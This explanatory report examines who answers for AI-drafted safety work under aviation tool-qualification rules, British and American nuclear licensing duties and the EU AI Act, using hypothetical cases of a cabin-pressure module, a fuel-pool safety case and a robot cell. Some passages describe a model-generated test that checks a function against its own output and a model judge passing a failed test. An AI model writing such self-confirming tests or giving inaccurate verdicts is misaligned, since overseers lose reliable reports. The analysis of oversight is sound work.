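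A language model writes the code. When the sensor sends an invalid reading, the code treats it as a cabin altitude of zero feet, which corresponds to sea-level pressure. The pilots would then see no fault message, and they would hear no alarm if the cabin later lost pressure.

In the first version of the example, people verify the module against every applicable objective. They review the source code against the requirements and run tests with both normal and abnormal inputs. They also review the tests and their results, and check that the tests have exercised the code thoroughly. One test sends an invalid sensor reading, which should produce a fault message, but the module reports zero feet and displays nothing. An engineer compares the actual result with the expected one, records a failure and sends the code back.

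The model needs no qualification here because people have verified its output, even though it automated the writing of code and could introduce an error. They vouch for the module on the basis of their own reviews and tests. The model's error rate affects how much work they have to do, but not whether they may use it.

The company still has to consider the model's weaknesses. The FAA notes in its comparison that DO-178C added a planning activity in which companies assess known problems and limitations of their tools and address any that could harm the airborne software. This activity is part of planning the development environment, so it seems to apply to unqualified tools too. If the company knows that its model often mishandles invalid inputs, it should plan for that before anyone reviews the code.

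The company can also undermine the human checks by having the model write the tests. Seres (2025), in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, gives the example of a generated test for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The test gets its "expected" temperature by calling the same function, so it compares the function's answer with itself. A similar test of the cabin module would expect zero feet because the module returned zero feet. Someone has to read the test itself, because it will pass even when the function is wrong.

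### The same module, with the model judging the tests

In the second version, people write the tests, but the language model reads the logs and marks each test as passed or failed. For the invalid sensor reading, the log shows an altitude of zero and no alarm, which would be correct at sea level, and the model marks the test as passed. The engineer reads only the model's summary, which lists all 300 tests as passed.

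The answer to all three FAA questions is now yes for the model as a judge, because it could fail to detect an error, nobody verifies its verdicts, and it has automated the review of test results. At Level B, it needs qualification to TQL-5. If the company also skips some source code reviews because the tests passed, criterion 2 applies and the requirement rises to TQL-4.

If the company doesn't qualify the judge, it can no longer justify leaving the code-writing model unqualified. That exemption depended on people verifying the module, and the verification now relies on verdicts that nobody has checked. The code-writing model would then fall under criterion 1, which requires TQL-2 at Level B.

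Checking a sample of the verdicts doesn't solve the problem, because the rest remain unverified. If the model has wrongly passed one of 300 tests and the engineer checks 30 verdicts at random, they have only a 10% chance of finding the mistake.

Qualification would require evidence that the tool meets its stated requirements. Kornecki describes how a company may run a trial period, verifying the tool's output and recording and correcting any problems. For the cabin module, engineers could judge the same test logs as the model and investigate every disagreement. But such evidence applies only to a particular version used in a particular way. EASA's guidance lists new tool versions among the changes whose impact a company should analyse. That analysis would be difficult if the vendor updated the model without notice.

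DO-178B also allowed qualification only for deterministic tools, which give the same output for the same input in the same environment. Some companies could meet that condition by running a fixed copy of a model on their own computers with settings that remove randomness. The model would still repeat its mistakes whenever it received the same input, so determinism alone would not make its assessments accurate.

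Seres says qualifying language models under DO-330 is not currently feasible and recommends that companies track all AI-generated material and record who has reviewed it. His company, Astra Labs, sells software for this kind of work, so it benefits from the recommendation. The advice is still sound, because a company that doesn't know which tests a model wrote can't show that people verified them.

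In many tests, the expected result is a fault message or a number, which an ordinary program can compare with the actual result. Such a program is small and predictable, so it would be far easier to qualify than a language model. A model is more tempting when the result needs interpretation, such as whether a cockpit display is readable, but then it is also harder to show that the model's judgement is as good as an engineer's.

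If the company did qualify the model, the engineer who signed the test report could say only that the company had qualified the tool and used it within its limits, rather than that people had examined the results and found them correct. The applicant would still answer for the module.

### New aviation guidance mostly concerns AI in operation

Regulators are writing more about AI, but mainly about systems on board aircraft or in air traffic control. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI-based systems in aviation products and operations, which would help apply the EU AI Act's requirements. The proposal doesn't replace the DO-178C rule on language models that programmers use as development tools.

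The FAA's AI roadmap, first published in 2024, has a similar focus. It advises against describing AI systems as if they were people, and keeps responsibility with the humans who design and use them. That principle would also suit engineering tools, but the roadmap sets no requirements for using them to draft code or safety documents. According to *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), the FAA distinguishes between AI that finishes learning before deployment and AI that continues to learn in service, which would need extra monitoring. The distinction is useful for an AI system that advises pilots but hardly matters for model-written software that doesn't change once written.

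The same paper describes existing regulatory initiatives as fragmented and exploratory. It explains that EASA has extended the usual development process with a parallel branch for preparing data and training and validating a model. A company building an AI system to detect runways could follow that branch, but one using a commercial language model to write the cabin pressure module usually couldn't, because it didn't train the model and can't inspect its training data.

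The industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE are due to publish a joint standard at the end of 2026, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It covers the development and approval of aviation products that contain AI, so it should help with the runway detector, but it is unlikely to settle how to use AI as an engineering tool.

Even for AI used in operation, responsibility need not rest with an individual. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) calls for an AI system's decisions to be traceable to "an accountable person or organisation". The framework excludes generative AI, and the paper describes AI for cockpits and air traffic control rooms as still at the research and development stage. Engineers can start using a language model to develop conventional software much sooner, because the finished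 aircraft need not contain any AI.

For now, companies that do this have to rely on the 2011 tool rule, which works well when there are written requirements to check the code against. It helps less if a language model drafts the safety assessment that comes before the software. The model might omit the possibility that the cabin pressure warning fails to sound, leading the company to assign the module to Level D instead of Level B. The programmers could then meet every Level D objective and still do too little checking. The engineer who verifies the safety assessment would have to notice the omission before coding began.

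## Nuclear plants: the licence holder answers for AI-drafted safety documents

A nuclear operator has to produce safety assessments for as long as its plant exists, and a hazard missing from one can do as much damage as the omission in the aircraft example. Nuclear rules give the main duties to the company that holds the licence, whereas European aviation rules give them to the organisation that designs the aircraft. The licence holder usually runs the plant but may have designed very little of it. It remains responsible when a contractor writes the safety analysis, and the main British and American duties contain no exception for analysis that a language model drafts.

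### A safety document for a fuel pool

Used reactor fuel gives off heat for years, so operators keep it in a deep pool and pump the water through coolers. In a hypothetical case, an operator wants to replace the pool's two cooling pumps one at a time. If the remaining pump fails during the work, the pool has no cooling. The operator needs a document showing that staff could restore cooling before the water boils, and an engineer has a language model draft it from the plant's records.

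The draft puts the fuel's heat output at 2.5 megawatts, but that figure comes from a record made before the last refuelling, which added freshly used fuel and doubled the output. The pool holds 1,500 cubic metres of water at 40°C, and heating it by 60 degrees to boiling point takes about 376 gigajoules. At 2.5 megawatts, that would take 42 hours, which is long enough for staff to install a spare pump in 30 hours. At the true heat output, the water would boil after 21 hours.

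The draft also omits the hazard that a damaged pipe could siphon water out of the pool, which might leave the staff even less time.

### What the British licence conditions require

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) regulates Britain's nuclear sites and attaches conditions to each site licence. Condition 14 requires the licence holder to have adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases, the documents that justify a plant's safety from design to decommissioning. The condition is binding. ONR's *LC 14*, a guide for inspectors, is not, but it describes the checks that ONR expects to find:

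- A suitably qualified and experienced person is responsible for producing each document.
- A peer reviewer checks that the author has identified the hazards properly and made acceptable assumptions.
- For more significant documents, people independent of both the authors and the plant's operations may also have to assess the case. The company's nuclear safety committee then considers it.
- Managers at an appropriate level approve the document before the work starts.

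The amount of checking depends on the document's safety significance. ONR wants companies to judge this by the potential hazard instead of the estimated risk, and to include any hazard that would arise if the work were badly conceived or carried out. This is particularly useful for AI drafts. The pool document concludes that the water is unlikely to boil. If the company used that conclusion to decide how much checking to do, the error would weaken the checks that might catch it. Under ONR's approach, the company has to consider how bad the result could be if the document is wrong.

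Condition 12 allows only suitably qualified and experienced persons to perform duties that may affect the safety of operations, or duties under arrangements that the other conditions require. Writing a safety case is such a duty. A language model isn't a person, so on a strict reading it couldn't draft a safety case. A more workable reading is that the engineer performs the duty and uses the model as a tool. This fits ONR's expectation that the company will specify who is responsible for each document. Under this reading, the engineer must be qualified to produce the document, so someone who writes good prompts but can't do the heat calculation wouldn't qualify.

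ONR's *Licence Condition 12* suggests that inspectors ask people to explain their roles, compare the answers with the written descriptions, and check that their competence records are up to date. ONR can also stop someone acting as a "duly authorised person", a role for people who control and supervise operations that may affect plant safety, if it considers them unfit. The wording doesn't extend this power to people who write or review safety documents.

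The pump replacement also needs a supervisor. ONR's Condition 26 requires the licence holder to appoint suitably qualified and experienced people to control and supervise any operation that may affect safety. ONR could therefore scrutinise the supervisor on the day more closely than the engineer who accepted the 42-hour figure the supervisor relies on.

### Buying in the analysis

Operators often hire contractors to write safety cases. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) explains that the licence holder can't delegate its overall responsibility to contractors. It must be an "intelligent customer", able to specify the work, supervise it and judge the result before accepting it. ONR treats the company's board as the ultimate intelligent customer. According to ONR, decisions about how to use and manage contractors contributed directly to several events and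 near misses. Its examples include the construction of reactors at Flamanville in France and Olkiluoto in Finland, the Buncefield oil depot fire in 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010.

If a contractor had written the pool document, the operator would have had to check that the contractor's staff were qualified, followed an appropriate method, and used the right data and assumptions. The last check could have caught the old heat figure. The operator would also have needed to know enough to challenge the analysis and lead the presentation of the safety argument, though not necessarily enough to carry out the detailed analysis itself.

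ONR defines a contractor as an organisation or person, not employed by the licence holder, that provides a product or service under a commercial contract. A company that sells an AI drafting service seems to fit this definition. However, ONR expects a contractor's staff to be as well qualified as the licence holder's own staff would be in the same role, and an AI company may employ nobody who has written a nuclear safety case.

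A traditional contractor may also use a language model without telling the operator. The operator could then check the qualifications of five experienced analysts who had done little of the analysis. Because the operator has to check the contractor's method, it has good reason to ask about AI use before signing the contract.

### Accuracy and design verification in the United States

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors. *Completeness and accuracy of information* (NRC, 1987) requires the information that licence holders and applicants give the regulator to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The same standard applies to records that the rules require the company to keep, so an AI-drafted record can breach the rule even if the company never sends it to the regulator.

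An American operator that submitted the pool document would give the NRC an inaccurate heat figure and an incomplete list of hazards. The rule applies regardless of how the errors arose.

The rule also requires companies to notify the NRC within two working days of identifying information with significant implications for public health and safety, unless another rule already requires them to report it. A company breaches this part only if it has identified the information and failed to report it, so a company whose staff can't recognise the siphon hazard will have nothing to report. It may still have breached the accuracy rule, but the NRC would first have to find the omission itself.

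Criterion III of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants* requires someone other than the original designer to verify a design, though both may work for the same organisation. The verifier can review the design, use an alternative or simplified calculation, or run tests. Criterion I, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, lets an applicant delegate quality assurance work to contractors, agents or consultants, but the applicant remains responsible for the programme.

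As with failure analyses for cars, the engineer who prompts a model and accepts its design should count as the original designer, so someone else has to verify the design.

A simplified calculation would work well for the pool. The verifier needs only the amount of water, the temperature rise and the heat output, and can finish in a few minutes. But the check is independent only if the verifier takes the heat output from current fuel records. If the verifier uses the draft's figure, the answer will again be 42 hours. The calculation also won't reveal the siphon, because it assumes the water stays in the pool.

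Criterion III covers designs, so it may not apply to a licensing document that only describes a design someone has already verified. The accuracy rule would still apply to every material statement in that document.

### Three regulators on human responsibility

In September 2024, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) and its British and American counterparts, ONR and NRC, published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper has a disclaimer saying it is neither a requirement nor guidance. It sorts AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how autonomously the system acts. Tools that help people design or maintain safety systems can fall into a group where failure is serious but people can verify the output before acting on it. An AI-drafted safety document also belongs in this group. The regulators call for robust verification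 here because an undetected error could significantly affect safety.

Some documents affect safety more than they appear to. In one of the regulators' examples, an AI system analyses maintenance data from the turbine plant and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then has more unplanned shutdowns, which shut down the reactor and put extra demand on its safety systems. An operator that treated the recommendation as ordinary paperwork might never send it to a nuclear safety reviewer.

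CNSC, ONR and NRC are less definite about responsibility than the licence conditions are. They write that when a machine makes decisions, the human "may or may not be responsible for the behaviour of the machine". They expect this to affect areas such as the licensing of reactor operators, but don't settle the question. The question mainly concerns individuals who work alongside AI, and it gives a licence holder no basis for disclaiming responsibility for a safety case. The regulators also warn of complacency, a form of automation bias.

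### What ONR's contractor found about people and AI

ONR has since published a longer study, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026). Adelard, a safety consultancy within NCC Group, wrote it under contract, so it is research for the regulator, not ONR guidance. Most of it concerns AI in nuclear operations, but it lists generating safety cases as a possible use.

Adelard discusses people and AI models in separate chapters. It treats human supervision, the design of human-AI interaction, and staff competence as characteristics of the wider system, and model behaviour, training, data and testing as characteristics of the AI component. Adelard considers it infeasible at present for an AI component to be as reliable as conventional software, so the wider system, including its human supervisors, has to make up for some of the weakness.

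Adelard notes that supervision works only if the supervisor can tell when to intervene and can do so successfully, and warns against adding people merely to absorb liability. The tool should keep logs and let users trace results to the data behind them, question the output and correct it. At the pool, a link from the heat figure to its source record would let a reviewer notice that the record predates the refuelling.

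The link would not help with the siphon. Adelard acknowledges that some AI errors have no observable symptoms, because a wrong answer can be highly plausible. Asking the model to justify its list of hazards would not help much either, since Adelard states that current AI technologies can't meaningfully explain their output.

Adelard is more optimistic about tasks where conventional tools can verify an answer. An AI system that proposes hundreds of bad designs and one excellent one can still be useful if engineers can reliably identify the excellent one. For pump layouts, they could do this with a simulation. No comparable tool can certify that a safety case includes every important hazard, so a high failure rate is much harder to tolerate in safety cases.

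Adelard's list of competences includes knowing how AI systems fail, judging the quality of data and understanding how ambiguous language can cause model errors. The most demanding item is knowledge of the nuclear work itself. Adelard writes that to own the AI system's output, people must be able to "in a sense, perform the task manually themselves", or do it with conventional tools. The list isn't final, and Adelard recommends further research to define the competences that users need.

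### How much expertise does the operator have to keep?

ONR lets an operator accept a contractor's analysis without being able to do the detailed work itself, while Adelard wants the user of an AI system to be able to do the task. Both positions are reasonable, because ONR can assume that the contractor understands the analysis, whereas the user of an AI system may be the only person who does.

When a contractor's engineer calculates how long the pool takes to boil, the operator can ask why she chose a particular heat figure. She may remember taking it from an old record, or the question may prompt her to check. The operator can rely partly on her expertise because she has done the analysis and can defend it. If the operator's own engineer gets the draft from a language model, there may be nobody else who understands it as the contractor's engineer would. The operator's own staff then need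 the expertise that ONR allows an operator to leave with a contractor.

An operator could therefore ask who could have produced each AI-drafted analysis without the model. If a named engineer at a contractor could have, the intelligent customer standard is probably enough, provided that the engineer has worked through the draft. If only someone at the operator could have, Adelard's standard is safer. If nobody could have, the operator shouldn't submit the analysis.

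Operators hire contractors for specialised work, such as modelling a reactor core, because no company can employ an expert in every kind of nuclear analysis. That is a good reason to keep hiring them. An operator that replaced them with an AI model and kept the same in-house staff would lose the contractors' experts without gaining any of its own.

### When the reviewers stop writing

Engineers usually learn to challenge safety analyses by writing them. Suppose an operator has eight safety engineers who write 40 analyses a year between them, or five each, and a new recruit needs to write ten before reviewing other people's work. At that rate, training takes two years. If a language model drafts 36 of the analyses and the engineers share the remaining four equally, each writes one every two years, and a recruit needs 20 years to reach ten. (The figures are invented, and reviewing drafts may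 teach some of the same skills.)

The company may not notice a shortage of qualified reviewers for some time, because its experienced engineers can still find errors in the model's drafts and qualified people fill every review post. The shortage appears when those engineers retire and the company has to replace them with people who have hardly written any safety documents.

The operator could give all four remaining analyses to its two newest recruits. Each would then write two a year and reach ten after five years, but the six experienced engineers would write none and might lose some of their skill. If the operator kept 12 analyses for people to write, the recruits could write seven a year between them and reach ten each in about three years, and the six experienced engineers could share the other five. The model would then draft 28 analyses instead of 36. Any estimate of the time that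 AI saves should subtract the time people spend writing the analyses kept for them.

ONR already expects operators to consider how their core safety capability could weaken over time, particularly if they contract out major parts of their technical work. Operators must also identify the posts that could affect nuclear safety and plan for the loss of people with scarce knowledge. These duties would work well for AI drafting if operators also checked what work the people in those posts still do themselves, since a list could include eight qualified safety engineers even if none of them had written an analysis since 2024.

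The joint paper also suggests that organisations consider maintaining a minimum level of qualification for jobs that AI augments. An operator could periodically test each reviewer by having them write an analysis without the model and asking a colleague to compare it with the model's version. ONR expects periodic re-authorisation for duly authorised persons, and a company could voluntarily do something similar for the people who review its safety cases.

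Operators also need a plan for losing the AI tool. ONR expects a company that depends on a specialised contractor for essential safety work to explain what it would do if the contract ended. An AI supplier could withdraw a model or change it so much that the operator no longer trusts its drafts. Someone at the plant would then have to do the safety work, such as calculating how long the water in the fuel pool would take to boil without cooling.

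## European Union: separate duties for human oversight and for robustness

The company that runs a nuclear plant is responsible for both the people who check a safety document and any AI tool they use. European Union rules on AI, by contrast, make human oversight and robustness separate duties, which often fall on different companies. This separation first appeared in ethics guidelines and is now part of the AI Act. The Act's strictest requirements will cover some AI systems that stop dangerous machines, but probably not a language model that helps an engineer identify a machine's hazards.

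### Two headings in a checklist

In 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, set up an independent group of experts on AI. The Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises the group's guidelines, which contain seven requirements. "Human agency and oversight" concerns whether people can make informed decisions and stay in control. "Technical robustness and safety" concerns whether the system is accurate, secure and reliable, and whether there is a fallback plan. Accountability is a separate requirement.

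In *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), the High-Level Expert Group on AI turned the requirements into a voluntary checklist. The table shortens some of the checklist's questions.

| Heading | Question | Who could best answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Have the overseers had specific training in oversight? | The organisation using the system |
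| Human agency and oversight | Are there procedures to prevent over-reliance on the system? | The developer and the organisation using it |
| Human agency and oversight | Is there a stop button, or another way to abort an operation safely? | The developer or installer |
| Technical robustness and safety | Are the development data complete and representative of where the system will work? | The developer |
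| Technical robustness and safety | Did you test the system by trying to attack it? | The developer |
| Technical robustness and safety | Is there a duplicate or parallel system in case this one fails? | Whoever designs the installation |

The checklist addresses all its questions to "you" and recommends that they be answered by a mixed team, which might include developers, purchasing staff, front-line users, lawyers and managers. The last column is therefore inferred from the content of each question. A firm that buys a language model can train its reviewers, but usually can't find out whether the training data were complete.

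The questions suit AI in operation better than AI used for drafting, since a stop button is little use once the model has finished a hazard analysis. The checklist's idea of a "human-in-command" is more helpful because that person can decide when to use an AI system. At the chemical plant, such a person could have told the engineer to list the hazards first and use the model only to look for gaps.

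The guidelines also connect human oversight with robustness. In a passage that *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces, they call for more extensive testing and stricter governance when people can exercise less oversight, other things being equal. This treats testing and oversight as partial substitutes, which is reasonable as long as good test results don't make the overseers careless.

### What the AI Act asks of providers and deployers

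The AI Act makes human oversight and robustness legal requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. It gives most duties to the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work. A company that builds an AI system for its own factory can be both.

Article 15 requires the provider to design the system for an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to keep its performance consistent throughout its life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and must resist attempts to alter its behaviour, such as tampering with the training data. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

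Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
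- interrupt the system and bring it safely to a halt.

The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the instructions for use and monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and suspend use.

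Neither company can provide effective oversight alone. The provider can add an override button, but only the factory can authorise a worker to press it during a busy shift. The factory, in turn, depends on the provider to disclose weaknesses such as poor performance in dim light. The provider is responsible for most of the work on robustness, but a deployer that controls the input data must make sure that data is relevant and sufficiently representative.

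The duties can also move from one company to another. Under Article 25, a company that turns a general-purpose AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, requires the original provider to tell the new one about known limitations and failure modes. The original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, so the new provider may take on the legal duties while knowing the least about how the model fails.

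### Two AI systems in one robot cell

Suppose a company builds a fenced cell where a robot arm stacks crates. A camera and a neural network stop the arm when they detect a person. The company has also used a language model to draft the cell's risk assessment, the machinery industry's version of a hazard analysis.

The draft lists the danger of someone walking up to the moving arm, but omits the danger of a colleague outside restarting the cell while a maintenance worker kneels behind a pallet, hidden from the camera. As a result, nobody adds a switch that the worker could lock in the "off" position before going in.

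Either AI system could contribute to the worker's death, but the AI Act treats them differently. Article 6(1) sets two conditions for classing AI in products as high-risk. The AI system must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws, or be such a product itself. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it before sale.

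The Act has a separate list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The list includes safety components used in running critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, but not the drafting of engineering documents.

The vision system is a safety component. The Act's definition covers a component that performs a safety function, meaning that it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. It also covers a component whose failure endangers people or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives almost the same example, a vision system that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop. The draft predates the Omnibus, but its explanation of a safety function is now part of the legal definition.

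The outside-assessment condition is less clear. The 2023 Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment for machine-learning safety components with "self-evolving behaviour". A neural network that stopped learning before it left the supplier doesn't evolve in the ordinary sense, and it is open to argument whether it counts under the regulation.

Devices that detect people are also on another of the regulation's lists. Their manufacturers can avoid outside assessment if they follow official standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. The European Commission would still class AI safety components on this list as high-risk, because a manufacturer's choice of procedure shouldn't determine the risk class. A manufacturer could reply that Article 6 refers to products "required" to undergo outside assessment, and that here the assessment is optional. It could also argue that the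 list covers detection devices sold separately, whereas its camera system is built into the cell.

The European Commission's interpretation won't necessarily settle this. Its *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) acknowledges that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Is the drafting model a safety component?

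A language model that an engineer uses to draft a robot cell's risk assessment seems to fall outside the definition of a safety component because it isn't part of the cell. The European Commission describes a safety component as something that is, or is intended to be, part of a regulated product. That can include a remote AI service that the cell depends on while operating. But the cell doesn't depend on the drafting model once the risk assessment is finished.

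The rest of the definition fits the drafting model well. If a vendor sells a tool for machine risk assessments, its intended purpose is arguably to prevent risks to health and safety. A general-purpose chatbot has no such stated purpose, but the vendor's advertising could give it one. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that, under the draft guidelines, a disclaimer against high-risk uses isn't enough if the provider's marketing encourages them.

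An AI system can be a safety component even if it only produces information. The European Commission counts a system that detects worn safety parts as performing a safety function, even though its output may be just a message to a technician. A drafting model that fails to mention the need for a guard probably isn't a safety component because, unlike the system that detects worn parts, it doesn't monitor a particular machine.

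The Omnibus also made it unclear whether a safety component must be part of a product. New Article 6(1a) excludes AI systems used only for non-safety aspects of functions such as convenience and quality control. Article 6(1b) provides that, despite this exclusion, "AI systems the failure or malfunctioning of which would endanger health and safety" count as safety components. Article 6(1b) doesn't repeat the requirement that the system be part of a product, so on a literal reading it could include a drafting model that omits a fatal hazard.

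A court would probably reject that reading. Article 6(1b) is an exception to the exclusion just before it, and the main definition still requires a component. The European Parliament and Council also explain in the recitals that they changed the definition because the old one risked classifying too many AI systems as high-risk. The Act's duties therefore seem not to cover AI-assisted engineering. This is similar to the ranking in TR 5469 that KAN criticised.

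Article 14 would suit the drafting model well. It is particularly concerned with automation bias where AI provides information or recommendations for people's decisions, as a draft risk assessment does. The article's power to override suits the robot cell less well, because a worker who could override the safety stop to meet a quota would be a hazard. For the vision system, useful oversight means watching for missed detections and having the authority to take the cell out of service.

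### What the Omnibus changed for machines

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties but did not change the wording of Articles 14, 15 and 26. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027 to AI in regulated products.

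The Omnibus also moved machinery to Section B of Annex I of the Act, which already included cars, trains and aircraft. The high-risk duties don't apply directly to products in that section. Instead, the Commission must add health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect certain articles of the AI Act. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028.

The articles that the Commission must reflect include Articles 14 and 15 and those on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents, but not Article 26. The robot cell's manufacturer will therefore have to design the vision system so that people can oversee it, but the Omnibus doesn't require the Commission to make the factory appoint a competent overseer with the authority to intervene. Existing workplace law partly fills this gap by requiring employers to train people who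 use machinery.

The rules are different for pressure equipment, which the Omnibus left in Section A. One of the European Commission's examples is an AI system that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown. Articles 14, 15 and 26 will apply directly to such a system if the pressure vessel needs an outside assessment.

| AI system | Articles 14 and 15 | Article 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that drafts a machine's risk assessment | Probably don't apply | Probably doesn't apply |
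| AI stop in a robot cell, if high-risk | Through machinery law by 2 August 2028 | Not among the articles machinery law must reflect |
| AI shutdown on a pressure vessel, if high-risk | Directly from 2 August 2028 | Directly from 2 August 2028 |

If the chemical plant had used an AI system to shut down its reactor, the law might have required the operator to appoint a qualified overseer with the authority to act. It probably would not have required an overseer for the model that left reverse flow out of the hazard analysis.

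Even the directly applicable duties have exceptions. The European Parliament and Council let the Commission limit some provider duties, including those in Articles 14 and 15, where a product law in Section A gives at least equal protection. The Commission can't use this power to limit the duties in Article 26. Designs already on the market also have a grace period. A supplier that sells one unit of its shutdown system in July 2028 can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes that design. The exemption apparently also covers private companies that use the system, so a plant might not have to appoint an overseer for it.

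### Machinery law and the drafted risk assessment

Even if the AI Act doesn't cover the drafting model, the robot cell's manufacturer still has to produce an adequate risk assessment. The 2006 Machinery Directive requires this now, and the Machinery Regulation, due to replace it in January 2027, will too.

The manufacturer first defines the limits of the machine, including its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as restarting the cell without looking behind the pallet. It then identifies the hazards, estimates how severe and likely the harm is, and decides which risks it must reduce. It should remove a hazard through the design if possible, then add guards or other protective devices, and use warnings only for the risks that remain. A sign telling people to look inside before restarting is therefore a poor substitute for a lockable switch.

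The manufacturer must record the risk assessment in the machine's technical file and keep the file for at least ten years. It also signs a declaration that the machine complies with the law and takes sole responsibility for that claim. The law doesn't specify who or what writes the first draft of the assessment, so the manufacturer remains responsible for the missing hazard even if a language model wrote that draft.

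Machinery law also gives the engineer a way to find the omission. One of its essential safety requirements is that an operator at the controls must be able to make sure nobody is in the danger zone, or the machine must be unable to start while somebody is there. An engineer who compared the cell with this requirement would have had to think about the worker behind the pallet, even though the draft didn't mention one. The requirements can't list every hazard, but they provide a check that doesn't depend on the model.

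The law is much less specific about supervision inside the company. It doesn't require a named, competent person to direct the risk assessment or an independent colleague to review it, as the functional safety standards do for some work. The person who signs the declaration for the manufacturer doesn't certify that they supervised the analysis. For most machines, no outside body has to read the risk assessment before sale.

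One duty in the AI Act does apply to the engineer's use of the language model. Article 4, on AI literacy, covers all providers and deployers, whether or not their systems are high-risk. When it took effect in February 2025, it required them to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since the Omnibus, they only have to take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, and don't have to guarantee any individual a particular level.

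The manufacturer must still consider its engineers' knowledge and experience and the context in which they use AI. A short course on how language models omit hazards would be sensible. But an engineer could complete the course and still lack the time to review a draft or the authority to reject it.

### Does appointing an overseer make oversight effective?

Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that laws such as the AI Act require oversight to be present without ensuring that the overseers have the capacity for it. Automation bias can make overseers miss the system's failures, and if the law then blames them, they become a "liability sponge", much like Porter and colleagues' liability sink.

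This description of the Act is too harsh. Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to understand, question and override the system, and Article 26 requires that overseers have competence, training, authority and support. A factory that assigned oversight to an untrained night guard with no power to stop the line would breach Article 26, even if the guard watched the screen all night.

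The criticism applies more strongly to what the articles leave out. Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight, and the Act covers two of them, causal power and epistemic access, fairly well. It is weaker on self-control, because knowing about automation bias doesn't necessarily prevent it, and neither article mentions having enough time. "Necessary support" could include time, but a manager could also take it to mean only documentation and a technical helpline. The Act does little to ensure that the overseer wants to find faults.

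To make the duties more concrete, Htin uses a formula from American negligence law, which treats someone as negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it prevented. Suppose an engineer could spend €2,000 worth of time listing the robot cell's hazards before opening the AI draft. If this cut the chance of a €3 million accident from 1% to 0.5%, it would save €15,000 on average, so skipping it would look negligent. (The figures are invented.)

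Htin warns that the calculation no longer holds when people can't verify the output with reasonable effort, as when an AI system detects tumours from patterns that doctors can't see. This warning applies to the vision system while it is running, because nobody could confirm each detection in the fraction of a second before the arm strikes. Protection against wrong detections therefore depends mostly on robustness, which is the provider's responsibility. The warning doesn't apply to the risk assessment, because engineers wrote risk assessments for decades without language models and can still do so.

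Htin proposes that deployers have a duty to design the overseer's work around how people think. In one example, a judge must enter their reasoning before seeing an AI risk score, then reconcile the two if they differ. Similarly, Siddique recommends that the engineer in the robot cell make their own assessment before seeing the AI's. Developers would have a separate duty to demonstrate robustness. If a developer's system caused unexplained harm, a court would presume negligence unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard.

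The proposal for developers has a weakness when applied to engineering tools. A developer could follow every step of a general risk-management standard without testing whether its model detects that a robot cell can restart with someone inside.

The AI Act's rules on human oversight have a similar gap. A company could voluntarily apply Articles 14 and 26 to its drafting model, choose an experienced engineer as overseer, train her and give her the power to reject any draft, all without measuring how many missing hazards she finds.

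## Can the supervisor catch the AI's errors? Evidence from hazard analysis and code review

A trained supervisor with the power to reject any draft can still sign one that omits a hazard. How much protection supervisors provide depends on how often they catch a language model's errors and omissions. Researchers have tested language models on hazard analysis many times since 2023 but have hardly tested the engineers who review the results, so most of the evidence about reviewers comes from other kinds of work.

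### Early tests with ChatGPT

Several studies use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that focuses on commands. The engineer maps who or what controls each part of a system, then asks whether each command could cause harm if it came too early or too late, went on too long, stopped too soon or never came. A command that could cause harm in one of these ways is called an unsafe control action.

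In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) tried the method on a water heater, using ChatGPT as it was in early 2023. They described three increasingly complex versions of the heater and asked the model 78 questions, such as whether opening the inflow valve too early could overheat the outgoing water. They then classified every word of the answers as correct and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect.

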